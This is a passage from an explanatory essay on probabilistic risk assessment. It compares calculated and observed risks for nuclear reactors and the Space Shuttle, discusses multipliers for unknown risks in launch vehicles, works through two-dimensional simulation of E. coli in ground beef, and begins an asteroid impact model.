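Wortman and colleagues argue that the usual assumption makes the estimates too optimistic. That follows if the covariance is positive, but it could be negative at a plant that takes its diesels out of service only in calm weather, when the grid is least likely to fail. The product would then be too high. Plant records contain far too few events to establish the sign or size of the covariance. Wortman and colleagues add that a Monte Carlo simulation has the same difficulty, because someone must first specify how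 the two quantities vary together. Their argument casts doubt on the precision of a calculated frequency but doesn't provide a corrected one.

They also question whether a constant core damage frequency exists at all. It is defined as the number of accidents per year that a reactor would approach if it ran forever under stable conditions. But climate change alters the rate of damaging storms, earthquakes come in clusters, and engineers keep finding and fixing weaknesses. Siu and colleagues cite these fixes to argue against relying on accident counts. The fixes also mean that the calculated frequency describes the plant as it was on the day of the analysis, so operators have to keep updating it.

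### Large releases

A damaged core does not by itself harm anyone outside the plant. Siu and colleagues list the estimated releases of radioactive iodine-131: 0.55 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) for Three Mile Island, 130,000 for Fukushima and 1.2 million for Chernobyl. All three accidents count equally in a core damage frequency, although the largest release was about two million times the smallest.

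Regulators therefore use a second measure, the frequency of a large early release, meaning one that reaches the surroundings before people have had time to leave. At Fukushima the evacuation began about 6 hours into the accident and the first reactor's release at about 15 hours, so Siu and colleagues do not count it as early. They count only Chernobyl, where the release began almost at once and the evacuation began more than ten hours later. One such event in 15,200 reactor-years gives a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Calculated values for 55 American reactors average about 4 × 10⁻⁶. The first rate is almost 20 times the second, but Chernobyl's design and operation were so unlike those of American plants that the gap is weak evidence about the American calculations.

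American reactors have had no large early release in 3,840 reactor-years. The statistical estimate from that record ranges from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, and its lower end depends mostly on what the analyst assumed before looking at the data. Most American analyses stop at Level 1, where there is at least one accident to compare with. For effects outside the plant, the NRC has used the results to choose accidents for closer examination, as in its *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* of 2012. Early deaths among people living nearby, the outcome the Surry analysts used to choose Observation 4, are the hardest to check. According to Siu and colleagues, even Chernobyl, the largest release on record, caused no early deaths outside the plant, so it provides no count to compare with the calculated figure.

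## The Space Shuttle: estimates before and after two accidents

The Space Shuttle made 135 flights between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles with their crews. On the 25th launch, in January 1986, hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring in one of Challenger's solid-fuel boosters, and the external fuel tank ruptured. In 2003, insulating foam from Columbia's tank punctured the leading edge of a wing during the climb, and hot plasma entered through the hole during reentry. Shuttle analysts could therefore compare their estimated probability of losing the crew with a count of actual losses, whereas reactor analysts have no such count for deaths outside the plant. But the shuttle count is only two, and most of the risk models date from after at least one of the accidents.

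### What the risk model contained

*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes a mature version of the model. It uses event trees and fault trees, like a reactor model, and follows a typical mission of 11.4 days through ascent, orbit and entry. Each phase begins only if the previous one succeeds. The model covers equipment failures, leaks of flammable fluids, structural failures, human error and strikes by micrometeoroids or orbital debris, but leaves out spacewalks, hazards from the payload and most work on the ground. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, instructors, analysts and managers contributed.

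The probability of losing the crew is very nearly the sum of the probabilities of the separate scenarios. The most likely scenario was a strike by a micrometeoroid or orbital debris, at 1 in 277 per mission. It was followed by catastrophic main engine failure (1 in 652), debris striking the vehicle during ascent (1 in 840), crew error during entry (1 in 1,220) and booster failure (1 in 1,530). The ten most likely scenarios made up about 74% of the total.

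The probability of losing the vehicle was 1 in 288 during ascent, 1 in 492 in orbit and 1 in 159 during entry, which add up to the same total of about 1 in 85. More than half of the losses would happen during entry, but only 14% of the risk began in that phase. For example, foam struck Columbia during ascent, and the vehicle broke up during entry two weeks later.

The 5th and 95th percentiles of the total were 1 in 123 and 1 in 59, which differ by a factor of only about two. As with reactors, the range reflects little of the uncertainty from scenarios that the analysts missed or misunderstood.

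### The successive predictions

NASA's managers once thought the chance of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to a newspaper report summarized in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of Shuttle operations, said the agency's estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects the later figures. The last column below gives the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights if each estimate had applied to every flight.

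| Date | Basis of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Challenger | NASA managers' belief | 1 in 100,000 | About one in a million |
| 1981 or 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., engineering judgment | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% to 0.8% |
| 1983 | Weatherwax, with more use of failure data | 1 in 35 | 90% |
| 1995 | PRA of ascent and entry, covering propulsion and three systems of the orbiter | 1 in 131 | 28% |
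| 1998 | Similar unpublished analysis that did not integrate the vehicle's elements | 1 in 234 | 11% |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full models, after Columbia | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 | 44% to 65% |

The sources conflict on some dates and figures. The fuller version of Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's paper, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, dates the Wiggins estimate to 1982, but its reference list gives July 1981 for the report. A chart in the 2014 version puts the 1 in 131 estimate in 1985 instead of 1995. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) report *Space Shuttle* (1996) supports the later date. It describes a contractor's model, completed in April 1995, with a median estimate of 1 in 145. The slightly higher 1 in 131 is probably the mean from the same study. However, GAO describes the study as the first assessment to include a complete mission,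 while Benjamin and colleagues call it limited. The 2014 chart also gives the range of the full models as 1 in 161 to 1 in 90. The 1 in 161 looks like a misprint for 1 in 61, since the versions of the model that Hamlin and colleagues report gave 1 in 67 and 1 in 85.

Two losses in 135 flights is an average of 1 in 68. If the risk had been the same on every flight, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 21. The record is therefore inconsistent with the estimates from the managers and Wiggins, but it is too short to distinguish between 1 in 35, 1 in 131 and 1 in 234. The 1995 estimate can also be tested on later flights only. About 60 flights remained when GAO reported in March 1996, and one of them ended in a loss. If the risk was 1 in 131 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 60 flights was about 37%.

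Hamlin and colleagues write that their estimate of 1 in 85 "highly agrees with flight history", which at the time was two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement is weak support for the model, because the analysts built it knowing about both accidents. The estimate also describes a vehicle that NASA had improved after each accident. If the improvements worked, the average risk over all earlier flights should have been considerably higher than 1 in 85.

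For years, NASA made little use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in its decisions. After Challenger, the National Research Council recommended PRA for the Shuttle, but GAO found in 1996 that engineers still ranked risks mainly by judgment. Some staff who reviewed the 1995 model objected that it relied too much on expert opinion and too little on actual failures. NASA argued that reactor analysts could draw on failure rates from hundreds of plants, while the Shuttle had far less hard data. The lack of data is a good reason to report a wide uncertainty range, but it weakens unquantified judgment too.

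### Rerunning the model on the early vehicle

In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), NASA's Teri Hamlin estimated the risk of earlier flights by adjusting the mature model to match the vehicle's design and operations at selected milestones, then recalculating the probability of losing the crew at each. The estimate was 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for the vehicle near the end of the program. An earlier version of the analysis, which Pearlman reports, gave 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

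Risk fell unevenly as flights accumulated. Hamlin found that it improved little over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the largest hazards. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Later changes reduced it further, until NASA followed a federal directive to stop using Freon when applying foam to the fuel tank. Many more pieces of debris then struck the vehicle, and the calculated risk rose by about 80%. The changes after Columbia brought it down by about 35%.

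These figures are the best available estimates of the risk the early crews faced, but they were made in hindsight. The analysts knew how the O-rings and the foam had failed, and they used that knowledge to set the probabilities for earlier flights. They could also learn from decades of tests and minor failures. John Shannon, the Shuttle program manager, said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. An independent test would need a prediction made before the flights it covers.

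The flight record does not independently confirm the retrospective figures either. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, as it did. Even if the risk had fallen to 1 in 90 immediately after Challenger, the expected number of losses for the whole program would be about 3.7, and the chance of two or fewer about 27%. On Hamlin's account, the risk took years to fall that far, which makes the expected number of losses higher and the chance of two or fewer lower. Either the program was somewhat lucky or the retrospective estimates are somewhat high, and two accidents are too few to tell which.

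NASA was still adding scenarios even to the mature model. James Orr, who worked on the Shuttle's flight software, describes in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015) how his analysis led NASA to add software failure. The retrospective then put that risk at 1 in 600 for the first flight, the seventh largest on the list. In September 1981, after the first flight, astronauts were practicing an emergency landing in Spain in a simulator when all four main flight computers froze. The same fault had been present on the first flight. According to Orr, the main flight software still contained more than 300 errors at the time of the Challenger accident. Engineers found them over the next 25 years, and only a small share could have killed a crew.

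### Taking the accidents back out

Benjamin and colleagues used the retrospective to ask how much of the early risk a competent analyst would have missed. They distinguished unknown risks, which nobody has identified, from underappreciated risks, which people know about but misjudge. Both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks. Engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle, but a run of successful flights had made NASA overconfident, and it had not sufficiently validated its models of foam damage.

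To remove this knowledge, Benjamin replaced two probabilities in Hamlin's calculation. For debris strikes during ascent and for catastrophic booster failure, he substituted the values assessed for the late, improved Shuttle, about 1 in 940 and 1 in 1,500. This lowered the total for the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. The same procedure at later milestones gave a second curve, representing what a detailed PRA might have predicted without the two accidents. The ratio between the curves is

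multiplier = risk calculated with knowledge of the accidents ÷ risk calculated without it

Before the 25th flight, the "actual" risk was 1 in 10, while the knowable estimate was about 1 in 50. The risk was about five times the estimate, so four fifths of it was unknown or underappreciated. Before the 87th flight, in 1997, the risk was about three times the knowable estimate, which still left out two thirds of it.

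The lower curve is a reconstruction, since nobody carried out a detailed PRA before the first flight. It may be too low, because the substituted values describe the boosters and foam after NASA had fixed them. An analyst in 1981 who knew the O-rings' weaknesses might well have entered a higher risk than 1 in 1,500. Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35, published two years before Challenger, was higher than the supposedly knowable 1 in 50. He relied more on failure data than Wiggins had, and such data can include the effects of failures an analyst would not think to model.

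The lower curve may also be too high, because removing only the two accident scenarios leaves everything else that engineers learned in 30 years, including the software errors, in the "known" part. For example, tests after Columbia showed that the wing edges were weaker than engineers had believed. That alone would have roughly doubled the calculated risk from micrometeoroids and orbital debris. These errors push the multiplier in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

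The factor of five also doesn't describe the predictions people actually made. Compared with Hamlin's figure of 1 in 10, Weatherwax's estimate was too low by a factor of about 3.5, Wiggins's by 100 to 1,000 and the managers' by 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues say their multipliers apply only to a full-scope analysis, not to one that knowingly leaves out important sources of risk.

### Other launch vehicles

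Uncrewed rockets have failed often enough to give better statistics. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1998. They counted 21 failures in the first five launches of each system that had flown at least five times, 75 launches in total. That failure rate of 28% is four times the average of about 7% over all launches of the 19 systems.

They then examined three families of rocket separately. Engineers developed the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz under extreme time pressure, and the initial failure rate of these rockets was about ten times the rate attributed to known causes. This ratio was about three for the American Atlas, which failed in ten of its first 19 flights, and about one for the American Delta. The Delta descended from the Thor, which failed in five of its ten first-year launches, and the Delta's designers had already replaced the components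 that proved unreliable.

These ratios measure something different from the Shuttle's. Most of the programs had no PRA, so the "known" part is inferred from the failure record itself. For Soyuz, the fitted curves start at 72% for all failures and 7.3% for known causes, which gives the factor of ten. That factor shows how much engineers improved the rocket by finding defects in flight. It is not evidence that anyone had predicted a 7.3% failure rate, and Soviet engineers in 1957 may have expected many of their first launches to fail.

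The early risk fell at a similar rate in all the programs. Benjamin and colleagues fit it with

risk after n flights = initial risk × e^(−0.018n)

which halves the risk about every 40 flights and reduces it to a tenth after about 130. They explain the common rate by a common policy of fixing each cause as soon as it showed itself. The Shuttle's multiplier fell more slowly than its total risk, from five to three in 62 flights, because engineers were reducing the known risks as well.

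The smooth curve does not match Hamlin's stepwise estimates well. It implies that risk fell by about 36% over the Shuttle's first 25 flights, when she found almost no reduction, and it cannot represent the increase after the foam change. A successful flight teaches engineers little about a hazard that did not strike, unless they notice damage and act on it. The Shuttle program learned most from two accidents that each killed seven people, whereas engineers could correct uncrewed rockets over dozens of failures.

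### Whether the multiplier applies to a new technology

The researchers turned their results into guidelines for systems that have not yet flown. They express each guideline as a safety margin to add to the known risk, but the multipliers below include the known risk.

| Multiplier | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | All four vehicles after 125 flights |
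| About 2 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, familiar technology | Delta |
| About 3 | Moderate time pressure and cost at least equal to safety, or new technology under pressure with safety first | Atlas, and a hypothetical Shuttle with the later improvements |
| About 5 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Shuttle |
| Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, technology well beyond past experience | Molniya and Soyuz |

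The guidelines depend on very few cases, with each of the higher rows based mainly on one vehicle. The researchers matched the conditions to the multipliers after they knew the results. They assign Delta a multiplier of two, although they put its initial ratio at about one. They also find factors of similar size for reactors, aircraft equipment and military systems, so the rocket results are less likely to be peculiar to space flight. But for aircraft and military equipment, they first divided the observed improvement by two to allow for better technology, a correction taken from the Shuttle.

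The researchers justify using a ratio by arguing that fixes often protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After Columbia, astronauts inspected the vehicle in orbit for foam damage, and the same inspection could reveal damage from micrometeoroids. Known and unknown risks would then tend to fall together. The researchers acknowledge that this reasoning fails when a fix narrowly targets one scenario.

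Technologies with no close predecessors pose a larger difficulty, because the guidelines assume that the estimate of known risk agrees with results from similar systems that have long operating records and full-scope PRAs. The Shuttle met part of this condition, because its launch vehicle drew heavily on the Titan rocket and testing had exposed many unknown problems before the first flight. A new technology such as AI may have no comparable baseline. If analysts have left out the scenario that contributes most of the risk, the correct multiplier could be 1,000 as easily as five. The Shuttle's factor, which came from two hazards that engineers already knew about, does not set an upper limit.

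The multiplier is easier to defend as a safety margin. If NASA will accept no more than a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew on a new vehicle, a multiplier of five means the calculated risk must be below 1 in 500. NASA's safety advisory panel asked for a healthy margin of this kind in its 2014 report on the agency's new rocket and capsule, the Space Launch System and Orion. Once flights begin, their results can replace part of the assumption. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016), by two of the same researchers, uses SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket to model how reliability grows with experience.

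## Contaminated ground beef: from bacteria in the meat to illness in small children

Food-safety analysts estimate harms that happen far more often than a meltdown or the loss of a Shuttle. People eat the same product millions of times, and health agencies record some of the resulting illnesses. One of the best documented hazards is *Escherichia coli* O157:H7, a bacterium that lives harmlessly in the gut of cattle and can get into meat at slaughter. In people it causes diarrhea, and some young children develop hemolytic uremic syndrome (HUS), a severe illness that damages the kidneys.

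Pouillot and colleagues use frozen ground beef as the first worked example for mc2d, their package for two-dimensional simulation. The example estimates the risk to children under three who eat from one contaminated lot. They warn that the data are fictitious and the model oversimplified. *Quantitative risk assessment for Escherichia coli O157:H7 in frozen ground beef patties* (Delignette-Muller and Cornu, 2008) describes a real study with nearly the same structure, done after a 2005 outbreak in southwest France. *Appréciation quantitative des risques en microbiologie alimentaire* (Delignette-Muller, 2012), a set of teaching slides, gives simplified values for children under five.

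| Stage | mc2d example (fictitious) | French example |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria per gram of raw meat | 10; when treated as uncertain, normal with standard deviation 2 | 6, with a 95% interval of 3 to 9 |
| How the meat is cooked | Rare 2.7%, medium 37.3%, well done 60% | Rare 9.7%, pink 41%, well done 49.3% |
| Fraction of bacteria that survive | Rare 1, medium 1/5, well done 1/50 | Rare 13% to 100%, pink 4% to 63%, well done 0.2% to 6% |
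| Serving size | Gamma distribution with shape 3.93 and rate 0.0806; mean 49 g | Weibull distribution with shape 2.2 and scale 83.3; mean 74 g |
| Number of bacteria swallowed | Poisson, with a mean equal to the product of the stages above | The same |
| Chance that one bacterium causes illness (r) | 0.001; when treated as uncertain, uniform from 0.0005 to 0.0015 | 0.0012 for HUS, with a 95% interval of 0.00053 to 0.0023 |

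The gamma and Weibull distributions suit serving sizes because they are skewed, with few very large values, and exclude negative ones. The Poisson distribution describes how many bacteria end up in a serving if they are scattered through the meat at random. Neither model includes bacterial growth, because the meat stays frozen until it is cooked. To get the French values, researchers counted bacteria in patties from the contaminated batch, fried frozen patties in experiments, and asked parents to choose photographs showing how they cooked ground beef for their children.

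### One serving

Suppose a child eats 50 grams of medium-cooked beef from the mc2d lot. The expected number of live bacteria swallowed is

10 per gram × 1/5 × 50 grams = 100

The actual number varies by chance, usually between about 80 and 120. Suppose it is exactly 100.

The last stage uses a dose-response model, which converts the number of bacteria swallowed into a probability of illness. Both examples use a single-hit model. It assumes that one bacterium is enough to cause illness, that each has the same small chance r of doing so, and that they act independently. A single bacterium fails with probability 1 − r, so all n of them fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The probability of illness is therefore

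P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

If the family had served the same portion rare, the child would have swallowed about 500 bacteria and the risk would have been 39%, compared with 1% if the meat had been well done. At low doses the risk is nearly proportional to the dose, but the curve flattens as the risk approaches 100%. The model has no safe dose, and a single bacterium carries a risk of one in a thousand.

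When the analyst knows only the average dose D and the actual number of bacteria follows a Poisson distribution, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−rD). The constant r can also vary between people. FAO's *Quantitative risk characterization*, a chapter of guidelines from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization (WHO), describes the beta-Poisson model, in which r follows a beta distribution across the population. r also depends on the outcome, since infected people often have mild symptoms or none. A Dutch model of raw steak tartare used 0.0093 for infection in children, nearly eight times the French value for HUS.

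### Why an average serving gives the wrong answer

Delignette-Muller asks students to estimate the French risk before they learn to simulate it. The worst case combines a 200-gram portion with cooking that kills no bacteria, and gives a 76% risk of HUS. The best case, a 10-gram portion cooked very thoroughly, gives 0.011%. Average values at every stage give 2.3%. A one-dimensional Monte Carlo simulation, in which serving size and cooking vary from child to child, gives an average risk of 6.5%, almost three times the estimate from average values. The middle 95% of servings carry risks from 0.5% to 34%.

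Most of the gap comes from cooking. Microbiologists measure the effect of heat in powers of ten. The average reduction over all French servings is 1.36 powers of ten, which would leave about 4% of the bacteria alive if it applied to every serving. But barely cooked servings contain most of the surviving bacteria, so about 14% of all bacteria survive if the reduction is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range for each cooking style. In the mc2d example, rare servings are 2.7% of the total and cause about a fifth of the illnesses.

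Using the average dose can also overstate the risk of infection. FAO reports that the contaminated patties in the Dutch steak tartare model contained 190 bacteria on average, although 64% of them contained only one. More than 90% of the bacteria were in the 0.11% of contaminated patties with over 1,000 each. An adult who swallowed 190 bacteria would have a 62% chance of infection under that model's value of r, 0.0051. Averaged over the modelled distribution of doses, the chance is at most about 5%, because even a patty with 100,000 bacteria can cause only one infection.

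### The same lot in two dimensions

The one-dimensional mc2d simulation treats the concentration and r as known, and gives an average risk of about 5%. The two-dimensional version treats them as uncertain, and requires the modeler to assign every input to one of the two loops described at the start.

- Cooking and serving size are variable, and the model assumes that their distributions are known exactly.
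- The average concentration in the lot and the value of r are uncertain, but the same for every child.
- The number of bacteria swallowed is both. It differs between servings, and its average depends on the unknown concentration. The risk of illness inherits both properties.

Pouillot and colleagues draw 101 pairs of values for concentration and r. For each pair they simulate 1,001 servings, which produces one curve showing how risk varies among the children. The software computes a statistic, such as the mean or the 97.5th percentile, for each curve, then reports the median of the 101 results and the range that contains 95% of them. The median of the mean risks is 4.6%, with a range of 2.4% to 7.9%.

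This model is simple enough to calculate without simulation, so the results have no sampling error. The percentiles in the table below rank servings by how dangerous they are before the number of bacteria in each one is drawn at random.

| | Low end of uncertainty (2.5%) | Middle | High end of uncertainty (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk over all servings | 2.3% | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| Median serving | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
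| Serving at the 97.5th percentile | 11% | 22% | 37% |
| Serving at the 99th percentile | 21% | 40% | 60% |

The differences down a column come from variation in cooking and in how much people eat. The differences along a row come from uncertainty, about two thirds of it in r and one third in the concentration. More laboratory work could reduce this uncertainty, but only a change in what families do, or in the meat, could reduce the differences down a column. Research to make the estimate more precise should therefore start with r, though efforts to prevent illness in children should look at cooking. Busschaert, Geeraerd and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis of a Two‐Dimensional Quantitative Microbiological Risk Assessment*, developed a procedure for ranking inputs by their effects on both variability and uncertainty, and tried it on a model of listeriosis from deli meats.

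In the two-dimensional run, the French example has a mean of 8.0% and a wider interval, 1.6% to 18%, or 16 to 180 cases of HUS per 1,000 servings. The mean is higher than the 6.5% from the one-dimensional run, probably in part because the interval for r extends further above 0.0012 than below it.

Treating the concentration as purely uncertain is a simplification. *Community-wide outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 associated with consumption of frozen beef* (King, Mailles and colleagues, 2008) reports that the plant made the batch behind the 2005 outbreak from eight mixes of ground beef. The first was heavily contaminated, with up to 20 bacteria per gram in stored samples, while later mixes had fewer than five or none. The concentration was therefore variable as well as uncertain, and a child's risk depended on which mix the family bought.

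### What a single loop hides

An analyst could put all the inputs into one loop and draw a new concentration, r, cooking style and serving size on each pass. The average risk would still be correct, at just under 5%, but a prediction of outbreak size based on the result would be wrong.

Suppose 1,000 children each eat one serving from the mc2d lot. In the single loop, every child has a separate concentration and a separate r, so high and low values cancel out over the group. The model predicts about 50 cases, with a 95% range of 36 to 63 and roughly a one in 3,000 chance of 75 or more. But the children all share one unknown concentration and one unknown r, just as the lorry transfers shared one unknown accident rate. When the two loops are kept separate, the expected number of cases alone ranges from 23 to 82, and the chance of 75 or more is about 9%. With the same beliefs about every input,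 the single loop therefore understates the chance of a large outbreak by a factor of about 300.

Nauta (2000), in *Separation of uncertainty and variability in quantitative microbial risk assessment models*, made this point with a model of *Bacillus cereus*, another food-poisoning bacterium, growing in pasteurized milk. The predicted size of an outbreak depended on how he separated uncertainty from variability, and an analyst who ignored the distinction could overlook a major outbreak. He wrote that microbial risk assessments commonly neglected this distinction. The Dutch steak tartare model, which Nauta and colleagues published a year later, includes variability but does not quantify uncertainty, and it gives no range around its prediction of 2,335 infections a year among 15.6 million people.

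FAO advises analysts to separate variability from uncertainty as far as possible, but accepts that this is necessary only if it affects the decision. It also warns that many data sets mix the two. When ten laboratories report ten different concentrations, for instance, some of the differences may be real and some may be measurement error.

### Uncertainty in the dose-response stage

Researchers cannot ethically feed *E. coli* O157:H7 to children, so the dose-response stage usually has the least data. Experiments on adult volunteers exist for some other bacteria. Vicari, Mokhtari and colleagues (2007), in *Second-order modeling of variability and uncertainty in microbial hazard characterization*, used one with *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of diarrhea. They refitted the dose-response curve to many data sets resampled from the original, to show how much the curve could have differed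 with other volunteers. They then added differences in susceptibility by age, estimated from American disease surveillance.

Uncertainty about the curve dominated the result, and age had only a limited effect. Vicari and colleagues concluded that tracing the main uncertainties consistently through an assessment appears to matter more than modelling variability in finer detail. Havelaar and Nauta (2007) published a comment on the paper in the same journal later that year.

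The conclusion may not apply to other bacteria. Delignette-Muller and Cornu found children under five roughly five times as susceptible to HUS as children between five and ten, so a French model without age groups would have missed one of the largest differences in risk. The resampling also covers only the error from having few volunteers, so it cannot reveal biases caused by who volunteers or how the trial is run. FAO notes that volunteers in feeding trials are typically young and healthy and usually take an antacid so that more bacteria survive the stomach. Using healthy volunteers probably understates the danger to the public, and giving them an antacid overstates it.

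### Comparing the prediction with reported cases

A model of *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef predicts all illnesses from one bacterium in one food, whereas surveillance counts only the patients whom doctors and laboratories identified, whatever the source of infection. FAO's *Quality assurance*, another chapter of the same guidelines, lists three adjustments to the surveillance count: extrapolating from the areas under surveillance to the whole country, adding unreported cases, and subtracting cases caused by other foods, water or contact with animals.

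The correction for under-reporting comes from a chain of conditional probabilities. For a case to be reported, the sick person has to see a doctor, the doctor has to ask for a stool sample, the laboratory has to test for the right bacterium, and the test has to detect it. If the four probabilities were 20%, 50%, 50% and 80%, only 4% of cases would be reported, and each reported case would represent 25 actual cases. FAO recommends calculating the correction separately for each level of symptoms, because people with bloody diarrhea are more likely to see a doctor.

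The French outbreak shows how uncertain the correction can be. King and colleagues identified 69 patients, of whom 17, or 25%, had HUS. In other published outbreaks, only 5% to 8% of infected people developed it. If that proportion also held in France, the 17 cases imply roughly 200 to 300 infections, three or four times the number identified. Most French laboratories did not routinely test for the bacterium, so many mild cases could plausibly have gone unnoticed. But King and colleagues also note that the strain may have been unusually virulent, in which case fewer infections were missed.

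HUS itself is easier to count, because nearly every child who develops it needs hospital care. The food safety agency Anses reports in its *Avis relatif à la détection des E. coli producteurs de shigatoxines (STEC)* (2017) that French hospitals notified 687 cases in children under 15 between 2011 and 2015, or about 137 a year from all causes. Laboratories found the O157 group in 210 of them, about 42 a year, and about a fifth of all cases had no laboratory confirmation. Some of the 210 children caught the infection from something other than ground beef. A ground beef model that predicted 137 cases a year would therefore be too high by a factor of at least two or three, even though it matched the total.

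A 2005 FAO/WHO assessment compared the predicted risks of illness from *Vibrio vulnificus*, a dangerous bacterium in raw oysters, with risks estimated from cases. The figures below are illnesses per million servings.

| Season | From case reports and consumption statistics | Predicted, curve applied to individual servings | Predicted, curve applied to average doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
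| Spring | 28 | 17 | 34 |
| Summer | 49 | 28 | 39 |
| Autumn | 19 | 5 | 23 |

The last column agrees well with the case reports, but this is weak evidence for the model, because the analysts had fitted the dose-response curve to the same reports. The column for individual servings is more informative. Its predictions were too low in every season, by almost three quarters in autumn. The analysts had fitted the curve to average risks and average doses for whole seasons. Because the curve flattens at high doses, applying it to each serving and then averaging gives a lower risk than applying it once to the average dose. For the final assessment, the analysts used the interpretation in the last column, which reproduces the seasonal totals but does not describe the risk from eating a particular oyster.

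### Fitting one stage to the total

When a model predicts too many or too few cases, the analyst can adjust an uncertain input until the total is right. FAO calls this anchoring, describes it as generally accepted, and lists American assessments of *Salmonella* in eggs, *Listeria* in ready-to-eat foods and *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef among those that used it. Analysts usually adjust the dose-response stage, because nobody can measure it directly in the population at risk.

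Delignette-Muller and Cornu estimated r in this way from the start. They found the values of r that were consistent with both their model of how many bacteria children had swallowed and the number of children who fell ill in the outbreak. This is a reasonable use of rare and valuable data, but it makes the estimate of r depend on every earlier stage. In the single-hit model, the average risk depends only on r multiplied by the concentration. If the true concentration was twice what the laboratory measured, the estimate of r is twice too high, and the model still reproduces the outbreak exactly. The estimate also depends on how many young children ate the contaminated meat. The supermarket chain recovered 37% of the boxes, and customers had eaten or thrown away the rest.

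Such an error does little harm if the model is applied to similar lots measured in the same way, because the two mistakes cancel again. It becomes serious when someone changes one of the stages. Suppose that in the mc2d example 10% of families really serve the beef rare, not 2.7%, because some parents were embarrassed to admit it, and that correspondingly fewer serve it well done. The true average risk is then 7.6% instead of 5%. An analyst who sees more cases than predicted, and who trusts the cooking survey, can match the total by raising r from 0.001 to 0.0016. But in the fitted model, rare servings cause 18% of illnesses, when the true share is 48%. A health ministry relying on the model might reject a campaign against rare beef that could prevent nearly half the cases.

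The analyst cannot find the mistake from the total alone and needs observations from the middle of the chain. In this case, asking the families of sick children how they had cooked the meat would quickly reveal it. FAO recommends that models have several points at which they can be compared with data, since the total can be correct even when the stages are not. It also notes that data used to fit a model cannot test it independently. Delignette-Muller and Cornu ran scenarios to validate their model, but agreement with the 2005 outbreak could not independently confirm it, because r came from that outbreak. If there are enough cases, the analyst can fit the model to some and test it on the others, but an outbreak with 17 cases of HUS leaves few to set aside.

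To fit the model, FAO recommends weighting all the uncertain inputs by how well they explain the observations. It advises against multiplying the result by a simple correction factor or discarding input values that don't match the data. In the cooking example, weighting would raise both r and the share of rare servings somewhat, and would show that the data are not enough to determine which of them was wrong. Weighting also makes the inputs correlated, so that a high r goes with a low concentration. A later simulation of the same outbreak would overstate the range if it drew r and the concentration independently.

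A fitted r is also hard to use in another model, because it reflects the errors in the exposure estimate used to fit it. FAO and WHO's 2004 assessment of *Listeria* combined mostly European contamination measurements with mainly North American consumption data and a dose-response curve from American cases. Partly for this reason, the assessors gave their main conclusions in words rather than figures.

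An error in r affects a comparison between two products less than it affects the estimate for either one. In 2002 the US Food Safety and Inspection Service compared ordinary steak with steak tenderized by blades or needles, which push bacteria from the surface into the meat. It estimated one illness per 14.2 million servings of tenderized steak and one per 15.9 million servings of ordinary steak. At such low doses the risk is proportional to r, so if r were ten times too high, both estimates would be too, but tenderized steak would still be about 12% riskier.

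## Asteroid impacts: from an uncertain orbit to people harmed

Asteroids have injured too few people for analysts to check their models against hospital records, as food-safety analysts can. But astronomers can remeasure an asteroid's path, the first stage of the estimate, on almost any clear night, so the impact probability can rise or fall sharply within days. NASA uses its Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk model for the later stages, from the upper atmosphere to the people below.

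### From the upper atmosphere to the ground

Mathias, Wheeler and Dotson simulated 30 million impacts in *A Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk Model*. Each run starts with random values for the asteroid's size, density, strength, speed, entry angle and location, then goes through four steps.

1. Follow the asteroid down from 100 kilometres as drag slows it and heat wears it away. When the air pressure on it exceeds its strength, half the mass becomes a cloud of debris and the rest splits into two stronger fragments, which may break up in turn. The height of the greatest energy release counts as the height of the burst.
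2. Calculate how far from the burst the blast exceeds normal air pressure by 4 pounds per square inch.
3. Calculate how far away the heat causes third-degree burns.
4. Take the larger of the two circles and count the people who live inside it.

For example, a 100-metre asteroid with a density of 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre and a speed of 20 kilometres per second carries about 63 megatons of energy. If it bursts 10 kilometres up, the blast radius is

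r = 2.09h − 0.449h²/E^(1/3) + 5.08E^(1/3) = 20.9 − 11.3 + 20.2 = 30 km

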